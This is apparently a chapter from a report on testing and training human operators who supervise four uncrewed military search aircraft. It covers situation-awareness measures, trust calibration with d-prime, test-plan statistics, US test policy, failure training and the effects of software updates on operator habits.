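"Aircraft 3, automatic report. There is a suspected launcher beside a barn, and the roof hides half of it. In villages, about half of these reports are right. The system is known to mistake covered hay trailers for launchers, and this error has not been fixed. The aircraft can circle for 6 more minutes. Check the image before reporting."

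The plain version drops "I'm so glad we agree" because the detector's agreement with the operator is not extra evidence. It replaces the apology with a warning about a fault that could affect this report, and the operator learns what to check and how much time is available. If the station reads the message aloud, it can say only "Aircraft 3, suspected launcher, check image" and leave the rest on the screen.

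## Testing whether operators understand the system and rely on it correctly

A clear message from aircraft 3 helps only if operators take it in and act on it, and designers have to test that with real operators because they can't judge it from the wording. The test should measure what operators know about the situation and, separately, whether they accept the machine's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. An operator may know that aircraft 3 is outside its tested conditions and still approve its report because four more reports are waiting.

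### Three measures of awareness

Suppose testers want to know how well the operator understands the situation around the barn. They could ask one question at each level of awareness:

1. Perception: Which aircraft are circling instead of searching?
2. Comprehension: Which aircraft has enough fuel to take over the northern strip?
3. Projection: If you give no new orders, which aircraft will head home first, and what will it leave unsearched?

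With SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, testers freeze the simulation at an unannounced moment, blank the screens, ask operators about the current situation and compare their answers with the simulator's record. An operator who could find an aircraft's fuel level on the screen in a second, but has not memorised it, gets the question wrong. The method also measures awareness only at the moments when the simulation is frozen, and testers cannot use it in real flights because they cannot pause them.

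In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a tester asks operators one question at a time while the mission continues and the screens stay on, and records each answer and how long it took. Operators who know where to look answer quickly. But operators may put off a question until they have time for it, so the method can miss the moments when they are most overloaded. A question may also prompt them to look at something they had forgotten.

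SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, has no right answers. After the mission, operators rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available (the supply) and their understanding. The short version combines the ratings like this:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator who rates understanding at 5, supply at 5 and demand at 6 scores 4. If demand is only 2 after a quiet mission, the same understanding and supply ratings give a score of 8. The score therefore partly measures how busy the mission was. Operators also can't report what they failed to notice. A Patriot crew watching a highly credible missile track might well have given its understanding the highest rating.

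### Endsley's comparison and its critics

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 reviews, SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected, such as one between two displays, in 85.5 percent of 152 studies. This rose to 94 percent in the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. The overall figure for SPAM was 64 percent.

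SPAM also interfered more with the work than SAGAT did. It harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found either effect. SPAM is more disruptive because operators must answer its questions while they keep working, whereas SAGAT freezes the task while they answer.

The 2026 review recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, but it notes that all its evidence for the method's validity came from reviews by Endsley, who devised it, though those reviews drew on more than 200 studies by many researchers. SAGAT's questions may also change the awareness they are meant to measure. Sarter and Woods argued in 1995 that the questions can act as reminders, and even a freeze that doesn't harm performance could teach operators what to watch.

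The sharpest criticism concerns the correlation between awareness and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. They re-examined 38 of her 46 papers, which reported 241 correlations, and a significance filter discarded 124 of them. The average correlation was 0.46 with the filter and 0.29 without it. Squaring these averages shows that the share of variation in performance associated with awareness falls from about 21 percent to 8 percent when the filter is removed.

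Endsley also gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that a typical study, with 24 participants, has a 41 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. If it tests three independent correlations of that size, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or 79 percent. Most such studies would therefore get full marks, even though each test would miss a true correlation 59 percent of the time.

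The critique doesn't cover Endsley's figures on how often each method detected a difference between designs, but these figures also count studies by whether they found an effect. They are therefore probably too high if researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, which is compatible with the lower estimate. A good SAGAT score is therefore useful, but it can't replace a measure of what operators decide.

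Most studies that compared SART with the other two methods found no significant correlation. Endsley attributes this to people rating their confidence and workload instead of their awareness, and a mission that turned out well may raise the rating. Confidence is useful when testers record it beside each SAGAT answer, because they can then see how often operators are certain but wrong. Operators who are right on only six of every ten answers they call certain will often be wrong and see no reason to check.

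### Inferring awareness from the body

Sensors could in principle track an operator's awareness without interrupting their work. Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025) tested this idea on 31 people in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. Participants ran a simple aircraft simulation with four tasks for 24 minutes while sensors recorded their brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of the three levels of awareness. The researchers then built models to predict the scores from the signals.

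The measure of success was Q², the share of the variation in scores that a model predicts in data it has not seen. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model predicts no better than always guessing the average.

| What the model predicted | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
| Total score | 0.36 |

The total is a respectable result for a first attempt, and brain and eye signals contributed most to it. According to the paper, the signals were useful at every level, because the models beat others trained on shuffled scores. But the comprehension result of 0.00 is of no practical use, and comprehension is where the Patriot crews' awareness first failed. The scores may be part of the problem, since six yes-or-no questions give a rough measure and someone who guesses will get three right on average.

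A tester can still use eye tracking for the narrower purpose of checking whether the operator looked at the image before approving a report. If the operator did not look, the tester can explain a bad approval without a theory about the operator's understanding.

### What a trust questionnaire leaves out

Many trials end with a questionnaire on how far participants trusted the system. A good score does not show that they relied on it correctly, because trust is an attitude, and operators can hold a sensible one without being able to act on it.

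An experiment in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) resembles the four-aircraft case and shows the gap. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. They could accept a label straight away or first look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds. For some participants all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70 percent of the time. In half the conditions, participants learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response.

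Without the information, people who had one poor drone gave all four similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often, so the poor drone lowered their trust in the good ones. With it, their trust ratings matched each drone's real reliability much better. Their accuracy was only slightly higher, however, and Shaw concludes that the improvement in trust did not lead to better performance, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

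A trust rating averages over cases, so it does not show which recommendations a crew accepts. Suppose the software is right on 160 of 200 recommendations, and a crew rates its trust at 80 percent, which matches the software's accuracy. If the crew accepts 80 percent of recommendations at random, it accepts 128 of the 160 right ones and 32 of the 40 wrong ones. It then judges only 136 of the 200 correctly, or 68 percent, while accepting everything would have given 80 percent.

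### Two crews and 200 recommendations

In this invented example, two crews each receive the same 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 wrong.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 152 | 144 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 30 |
| Share accepted | 90 percent | 77 percent |
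| Cases judged correctly | 164 (82 percent) | 174 (87 percent) |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.96 |

Crew A accepts more of the machine's outputs and would probably report more trust. But the machine alone is right in 80 percent of cases, so crew A improves accuracy by two percentage points, while crew B improves it by seven.

The last row, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well a crew can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, apart from how willing it is to accept recommendations in general. The measure assumes that each recommendation strikes the crew as more or less convincing, and that the crew accepts those above some threshold. Right recommendations are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a value of 0 means the crew can't tell the two groups apart.

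d′ = z(share of right ones accepted) − z(share of wrong ones accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Crew A accepts 95 percent of the right recommendations and 70 percent of the wrong ones, which gives 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12. Crew B accepts 90 percent and 25 percent, which gives 1.282 + 0.674 = 1.96.

Measuring a crew's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones separately from its threshold for accepting them helps in choosing a fix. A commander might tell crew A to be more sceptical. If it raised its threshold until it accepted only 10 wrong recommendations, as crew B does, then with a d′ of 1.12 it would accept only about 108 of the right ones, and its score would fall to about 69 percent. Crew A needs better evidence on the screen, or more time to look at it, before being more sceptical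 can help.

The example also shows why a test needs to include enough machine errors. Two equally good crews would differ in overall accuracy by five points or more about one time in six by chance, so 82 against 87 percent is weak evidence of a real difference. But one crew accepted 28 of 40 wrong recommendations and the other accepted 10 of 40, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that large.

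Accuracy and d′ do not measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. Crew B accepts 18 fewer wrong recommendations than crew A but rejects 8 more right ones. Crew A is therefore the better choice only if wrongly rejecting a recommendation does more than 18 / 8 = 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly accepting one. That could be true when a ballistic missile is heading for a city, but wrongly accepting is more likely to be the worse mistake when another unit may use the report to open fire on a barn.

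### Trust in collaborative combat aircraft

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used equipment much closer to military practice. Each participant sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to control four collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly with a crewed fighter. The 28 participants were 14 military pilots, with about 1,600 flying hours on average, and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Both researchers work for CAE USA, a training company that paid for the study.

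Participants had to find and destroy enemy air-defence radars. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five radar signals, some from real targets and others from decoys. The software combined the four aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score. Under the rules, a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score against each aircraft's own data. After each decision they learned whether they had been right.

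Participants each flew four missions, which differed in how often the recommendations were right and in whether some fishing boats turned hostile and had to be avoided. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet throughout and filled in a longer questionnaire after each mission.

Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad ones. People also followed the recommendations more and identified the signals more accurately when the recommendations were mostly good. The ratings on the tablet did not correlate significantly with accuracy or compliance, but the longer questionnaire did, at 0.41 for accuracy and 0.48 for compliance.

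Trust fell when the machine got worse, which is reassuring, but the experiment is weaker evidence about correct reliance. People who simply obey the system will score well when it is good and badly when it is bad. A better machine therefore raises both trust and accuracy, which could produce the correlations even if people who trusted it more decided no better than others. Checking this would require counting how often participants accepted right and wrong recommendations, as in the two-crew example. The correlations also use about 80 mission scores from only 28 people, apparently treated as independent. Bakdash and colleagues criticise that practice in the awareness studies because it makes results look more certain than they are.

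Scielzo and Lin also report that the first few recommendations set the level of trust for the whole mission. According to their text, trust stayed high in a mission that began with three good recommendations and ended with two bad ones. But their design table lists all of that mission's recommendations as bad, and it also disagrees with the text about another mission. The text is probably right, since otherwise people gave high ratings to a system that was never correct. Researchers should repeat the study, because the finding would matter a great deal to an operator whose flight starts over easy terrain and ends over a village.

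Testers can learn from two problems in the experiment. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wrist sensors, and the experimenters made mistakes, so only the pilots' heart data were usable. The hostile boats also may not have kept people busy enough to show the effect of workload.

### A test plan for the four aircraft

The test operators should come from the units that will receive the aircraft and have taken only the ordinary training course. People who helped with the design know what each symbol was meant to show, so they can read a confusing screen correctly. Some of the operators should be newly qualified, because people with that little experience may end up operating the system, as happened with Patriot.

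The test should resemble a real shift, with radio calls from the commander, a handover and a stretch of night duty. Reports should arrive in bursts, perhaps 20 in ten minutes and then hardly any for half an hour, so that testers see operators both overloaded and bored. Testers should measure workload to confirm that it is high during the bursts.

The testers then plant machine errors, and write down the correct response to each before the trial begins. For the four aircraft these could include:

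- a covered hay trailer that the detector labels as a launcher
- ice on a camera, with the aircraft still reporting that it has found nothing
- a position that is 40 seconds old but looks current
- a planner that still works to yesterday's search boundary
- two aircraft that make the same mistake about the same object.

Operators become more watchful if testers plant errors frequently, but a test with rare errors takes too long. If the planner errs once in 100 recommendations and makes 60 an hour, testers need about 67 hours to see 40 errors. A reasonable compromise is to run some sessions at the expected error rate and others at a higher one, and to report the results separately. Testers should also count each operator's first encounter with an error separately, because the same fault won't surprise that operator again, though this gives only twelve such encounters in a test with twelve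 operators.

Tests of degraded communication links need the same care. Testers can cut the data rate from 100 kilobits per second to 10, delay the pictures from one aircraft, and stop all transmissions from another without warning. They should do this during busy periods as well, since an enemy may jam radios then.

The 2026 review gives a practical procedure for measuring situational awareness with SAGAT. Operators first complete three to five practice trials. Testers then freeze each scenario at random times, at least two or three times in total, starting no earlier than the third minute and leaving three to six minutes between freezes. Each freeze lasts at most two minutes and covers 10 to 15 questions. Testers don't add up scores across the three levels of awareness. Some sessions should have no freezes, so that testers can check whether the questions themselves were keeping operators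 alert.

Finally, the plan should include trials of the operator alone and the machine alone, for comparison with the team. The detector's accuracy figures can't replace a trial of the team. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

### What 60 trials without a failure prove

Suppose operators notice a lost data link in time in all 60 trials. The true failure rate could still be about 5 percent. If it were p, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5 percent, the usual limit for calling a result unlikely, gives:

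p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9 percent

When no trial fails, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The table gives the number of failure-free trials testers need to support a claim with 95 percent confidence.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 59 |
| Below 1 percent | 299 |
| Below 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

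The example requirement for spotting a lost link set a success rate of 95 percent. Sixty trials without a failure are just enough to demonstrate that rate. With one failure, testers need 93 trials in total.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but trials with the same operator are rarely independent. If six operators do ten trials each and one has misunderstood a symbol, that person may fail repeatedly while the others never do. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one operator's trials, the 60 trials provide only as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the failure rate could be as high as 13 percent. Adding operators therefore provides more information than adding trials with the same ones. For the first encounters with an error, twelve successes out of twelve are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 percent.

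Simulation can test the software thousands of times, but it can't supply that many trials with human operators. Operator trials alone therefore can't establish with confidence that the failure rate is very low. A military service that needs that confidence has to limit where the system operates or add a safeguard whose failures are unrelated to the operator's.

### US test policy and the test office

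US rules call for much of this, at least for some kinds of AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing (testing whether a system works in realistic use) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 together with *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general instruction on operational testing.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the model with the rest of the system and its users, including how usable the system is and how far people can interpret its decisions. It also requires independent test data that developers never see, which must resemble real operations and include conditions missing from the training data. For the four aircraft, this might mean villages in snow if the detector was trained only on summer pictures. The manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators,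 though the results of Smith and colleagues suggest that physiological measurements can't yet replace asking operators questions.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would cover the aircraft's detector, but not a route planner that learned by trial and error or a language model that summarises reports for the operator. Operators may find the behaviour of these excluded components hardest to predict, and a programme that uses them has to write its own test procedures.

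In 2025 the Department of Defense published two guidebooks for the earlier, developmental stage of testing: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February and a companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that guidebooks tell practitioners how to meet the requirements set out in instructions and manuals.

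Under the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions for the systems that the office oversees. The office checks the services' testing from outside. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. Its current staffing may differ, but an office of that size can examine fewer programmes closely. More then depends on the services' own test agencies, which may be under the same pressure to field equipment quickly as the programmes they test.

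### Results that should stop a fielding decision

The service should fix its stopping rules before the trials start, because a schedule makes it tempting to explain bad results away afterwards. For the four aircraft, any of these should stop the decision to field the system as designed:

- Operators accept wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones, in a role where their review is supposed to be a safeguard.
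- The operator and machine together do worse than the machine alone or the operator alone, and no legal or moral reason outweighs the loss.
- Operators approve reports at the same rate inside and outside the operating envelope.
- Operators can't stop or redirect an aircraft within the time the mission allows, with the data link at its worst expected quality.
- An operator gives a correct order and an aircraft does something the operator did not intend, as happened with the launchers in Hawley's account of the Hornet.
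- People who helped with the design pass, but ordinary operators fail.
- Testers find a dangerous fault that nobody has fixed, and operators have no warning of it that they can use during a mission. Patriot went to war in this condition.
- The trials were too few, or too easy, to support the failure rate that the service has promised.

The programme can continue after a result on this list. If operators cope with three aircraft but not four, or over fields but not in villages, the service can test and then field a version limited to the conditions they can handle. The software should enforce that limit, for example by blocking the assignment of a fourth aircraft.

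## Training operators and handling software updates

Even a system that passes its tests will sometimes fail, and the display can warn operators only about failures that the software detects. If aircraft 3 mistakes a covered hay trailer for a launcher, its report looks like a correct one. Operators have to learn beforehand where the detector makes such mistakes and what they look like on the screen. They also have to practise taking over, because someone who has only read how to steer aircraft 3 by hand may take too long with six minutes left and four reports waiting.

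The U.S. Air Force's 2019 report borrows from research on human teams the distinction between taskwork, which a member can do alone, and teamwork, which is coordination. Recognising a launcher in a photograph is taskwork, while noticing that one aircraft has been silent for too long and giving its assigned strip to another is teamwork. A course that drills only recognition does not train operators to coordinate.

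### The case for simulation

The report bases its case for simulation on a 2017 review by McEwan and colleagues, which covered 51 studies of 72 attempts to improve team performance. The attempts were of four kinds: classroom lessons on good team behaviour, interactive workshops, simulation exercises, and after-action reviews, in which a team discusses what it did in a real operation. Classroom lessons did not work, while the other three methods helped to varying degrees. The report rules out workshops and after-action reviews because machines could not hold the necessary conversation. It concludes that simulation is "our only feasible means" of training people and machines together, at least for the near future.

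This was too strict even in 2019. Operators can review a flight without any communication from the machine, by replaying the recording and looking up what data the aircraft had when it sent each report.

Language models have since removed the obstacle named in the report, but a review also needs a true account of why the aircraft acted as it did. Suppose an operator asks why aircraft 3 left the barn early. A language model with access to the planner's log could answer that a stronger headwind made the departure time three minutes earlier. Without the log, it could produce an equally fluent answer about a fuel leak, and the operator would form a false mental model. The language model should therefore show the log entry behind each claim and indicate when there is none. For the detector, the log may contain only scores, so nobody at the review could explain its output.

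An operator who learns in the review that she called for help too late can call earlier next time, but the aircraft will repeat its mistake until engineers change the software. The review therefore has to end with a request to the engineers and a warning to other crews.

Simulation is still the best choice for the main training method because it can produce dangerous failures on demand without endangering anyone. Military simulations already combine people in real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces, and the 2019 report proposes adding autonomous systems to them. It also proposes adding simulated people to the programs that train the machines. Those programs can run much faster than real time, but the machines will learn useful behavior only if the simulated people act like real ones.

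The simulated aircraft also have to fail in the same way as the real ones. A simulated detector that makes mistakes at random would teach operators to expect them anywhere, although the real detector makes most of its mistakes in villages. Running the real detector on recorded images avoids this problem.

### Meeting failures in training

Warning people that a machine can fail may have much less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, software raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that this software could fail. For about half of them, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for 2 of 10 faults.

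The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The software missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The results cover 23 students.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
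| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

By the second missed alarm, the groups were nearly equal, probably because the group that had only been warned had learned from the first what the other group learned in training. Learning it in training matters with a weapon system because the first failure outside a simulator may kill someone, as it did with Patriot.

The last row shows how narrow the lesson was. Students who had learned to watch for missing alarms were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had met false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but apparently watched no more closely when there was no alarm. A course therefore has to stage failures of each function. For the four aircraft, it might include these:

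| Function | Failure to stage | What the operator sees | What to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Aircraft 4 flies over a launcher with ice on its lens | Nothing | Opening pictures from an aircraft that has been quiet for a while |
| Labelling | The detector labels a hay trailer as a launcher | An ordinary report | Looking for wheels and tubes before reading the label |
| Route planning | The planner uses yesterday's boundary | A tidy route | Comparing the boundary with the orders, then redrawing it |
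| Data link | The link drops while the operator is steering | A frozen position | Leaving the aircraft to its stored route and reassigning its strip |

The groups were tiny, and the 18 percent was probably 2 people out of 11. The test also took place on the same day as the training, so it can't show whether the effect would last for months.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, support the main result with a larger experiment, which tested 88 students in the same simulation. Half saw the software give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, after their training had ended. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. It made no significant difference whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one. But with only 11 errors in total, the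 experiment had little chance of showing how quickly the effect of an early failure fades.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have looked at it without properly taking it in. Instructors should ask trainees what the image showed, because checking only whether they opened it would miss this problem.

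The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it. The experiments are compatible with this, since encountering failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them. A service should use failure training to supplement display warnings and software limits, not to replace them.

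Failure training can also make operators trust the system too little. Missing 2 faults in 10 during training may be far worse than the real system's record, and in Reichenbach's experiment trust fell sharply after a single failure and recovered slowly. Instructors can explain that the failure rate is artificial, then end the course with sessions at the rate testers measured.

Trainees who see aircraft 3 fail may start to doubt the other three. In Shaw's experiment, one poorly performing drone made students doubt the others. But according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, researchers found no evidence that a bad experience with one uncrewed aircraft affected how fighter pilots in a simulator viewed similar ones. Lyons, one of the researchers, said the result needs replication. Whether doubt should spread depends on the fault. Operators need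 to learn which faults the aircraft share, because ice on a lens affects one aircraft, while a detector that mistakes hay trailers for launchers will do so on all four.

### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic system

The F-16's ground-collision system, which briefly takes control to prevent a crash, is the best-documented military example of automation that operators came to trust through use. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who leave it on. Many pilots disliked the idea of the system at first, according to Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*.

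*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers decided when the system should act. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety. The time between that limit and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground became the "nuisance budget". If the system acts within this period, a pilot will not feel that it interfered too early.

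Lyons and colleagues then interviewed 15 test pilots. The lack of false alarms mattered most to them. They had also seen how reliable the system was in tests. They could anticipate when it would take over because two arrowheads on the display come together as the aircraft approaches that point. The system's manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, was the one they had learned to fly themselves.

The pilots who flew the aircraft in ordinary service came to a similar view. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that they generally trusted the system appropriately. They kept a healthy scepticism, attributed faults to hardware problems, and knew that it had saved lives. The manufacturer's own count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, but it does not measure whether some pilots had begun to take more risks.

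Lyons and colleagues consider that possible, because the arrowheads also show a pilot how much lower he can go. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, cite research in which car drivers reacted to anti-lock brakes in the same way, driving faster and closer to the car in front. Christianson and colleagues want training to cover this tendency as well as the machine's limits, and want units to monitor operators as well as software.

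The F-16 studies rely largely on what pilots said about their own trust, but they suggest that seeing a system perform well builds trust better than reassurance does. The operator of four aircraft has a harder time seeing how well the system performs. A pilot whose aircraft pulls up just above a hillside has good evidence that the system was right, but an operator who reports a launcher beside a barn may never hear what the object was, and so may learn very little about the detector even after a thousand reports. The unit could help by investigating a random sample of reports after each mission and telling operators the results.

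Two public comments from 2026 also stress experience, though neither describes how a unit trains. According to Defense News, former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said in July that simulations and exercises would be key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft. In September, *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reported on a drone defence panel at which Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, said he expected people to begin "in the loop" and eventually work outside it. If so, the first crews would know how to do the job by hand but would get less practice as the machine took over. Later recruits might never learn unless the service keeps manual operation in the simulator course.

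### When a more accurate version makes the team worse

Operators who have learned where a system fails can lose the benefit of that knowledge when engineers update the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on every blue square, which players could learn because they saw the result of each decision. They could pay for a perfect answer, for no net gain, or accept Marvin's advice, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong.

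After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For some players, it now failed only on small blue squares, so the update introduced no new mistakes. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to get right. The first kind of update improved the team's performance, but the second left teams worse off than if Marvin had not been updated, because players had to learn a new pattern.

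The payments help explain the size of the harm. A player who always knew when Marvin was right would average 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The update could therefore add at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting one piece of bad advice cost 16 cents. When the losses from mistakes are large compared with the gains from better accuracy, even a short period of relearning can outweigh the benefit of an update. Military operators rarely see the result of each decision, so they may also relearn more slowly than the players did.

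Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves the old version's successes:

Compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new mistakes. The score does not count old mistakes that the update fixed, so it needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

In a hypothetical example, a detector labels 1,000 objects, half in open fields and half in villages. The operator has learned to accept the labels in fields without checking them and to check every label in villages, which catches 80 percent of the detector's mistakes there.

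| | Old version | Incompatible update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels over fields, out of 500 | 480 | 430 | 480 |
| Right labels in villages, out of 500 | 320 | 430 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| Old right labels that are still right | | 720 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Compatibility score | | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mistakes left after the operator's checks | 56 | 84 | 44 |

With the old version, 20 mistakes over the fields go unchecked and 20 percent of the 180 in the villages get through, for a total of 20 + 36 = 56. With the incompatible update, 70 mistakes over the fields go unchecked and 20 percent of the 70 in the villages get through, for a total of 70 + 14 = 84. The team therefore makes 28 more mistakes than before, even though the detector makes 60 fewer.

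An operator who knew about the change could check the fields too and reduce the mistakes to 28. At 90 seconds each, the checks would take 25 hours instead of 12.5, so the service might need a larger crew to benefit from the better detector.

The score of 0.90 is falsely reassuring because it counts all new mistakes equally, even though 60 of the 80 in this example are over the fields, where the operator doesn't check. Bansal and colleagues also define a local compatibility that rules out new mistakes only where the person trusts the software. Testers can approximate it by calculating the score separately for each condition in which operators usually accept reports unchecked.

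Ordinary training methods do not guarantee that an updated model will be compatible with the one it replaces. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first model in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A mature detector would probably change less between versions than these models, because the first ones had so little data.

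Engineers can tell the training process to avoid new mistakes. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

New loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

If λ is 1, each of those examples counts twice. In tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. A fully compatible detector may therefore be worse than one whose new mistakes crews have learned to expect.

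### A procedure for each release

Crews need to know about a change before they fly with it. For the four aircraft, each release could go through these steps:

1. List the changed behaviours. Engineers run both versions on the same recorded flights and sort the differences by terrain, light and type of object. They also list new wording, alarms and default actions, which an accuracy test will not reveal.
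2. Retest the detector and the team. If the new version correctly labels 300 field objects that the old one got right, the rate of new mistakes in those conditions is probably below 1 percent. Some of the test operators should be experienced with the old version, because beginners have no habits for the update to upset.
3. Brief the crews on what they must do differently.
4. Retrain them in the simulator if a habit that used to be safe is now dangerous. The simulator must receive the new software first.
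5. Release the new version to one unit, and keep the old one ready to reload. Decide in advance what would trigger a return, such as a set number of false reports over open fields.

The briefing can be very short. For the incompatible update in the example, it could read:

"In version 8, about 1 label in 7 is wrong over open fields, up from 1 in 25, and about 1 in 7 is wrong in villages, down from 1 in 3. Operators should also check field reports."

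Returning to the old version is also a change, so crews need a briefing for that too. All four aircraft should run the same version. If they can't, the display should show which version each aircraft is running, because a habit that is safe with one aircraft may be a mistake with another.

Commercial pressure can lead a company to present a large change as a small one. Christianson and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. New engine positions changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software to make it fly like the older model. This let the company present the MAX as an update to an existing aircraft and avoid extensive pilot retraining. On two flights, a sensor sent wrong data and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both airliners crashed, killing everyone on board. A military programme under pressure to deliver might also call a release minor to save simulator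 time. The amount of retraining should depend on what operators have to do differently, even if little code has changed.

Faster updates will make it harder to keep operators trained. Christianson and colleagues describe how the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing planned to use machine learning to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, which can take several years. They praise the wing's gradual approach, though Christianson was about to become its vice commander. If new versions arrive every month, the unit may not have time to train on each one, and it may be better off combining several small changes into one release.

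### Systems that learn in service

A system that learns during operations changes without scheduled releases, so there is no obvious time to retest it or brief the crew. If the four aircraft learn separately, they will also start to behave differently from one another, and the operator will need a different mental model for each.

The software may learn from the operator's mistakes. In the earlier base-rate example, 95 of the detector's 185 reports were false. If a tired operator approves all of them and the software treats each approval as a correct answer, 51 percent of its new examples of military vehicles will be mislabeled. The detector will then become more confident when it classifies hay trailers as military vehicles, and its agreement with the operator will appear to improve. An enemy could cause similar damage by parking decoys where the aircraft search.

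The detector is safest if it collects data in flight but learns on the ground. Analysts check the labels, engineers retrain the detector, and the new version goes through the release procedure. This delays improvements, which may be harmful if the enemy changes its camouflage every week. A service could shorten the delay by keeping a fixed set of test images and a few operators available for retesting at short notice.

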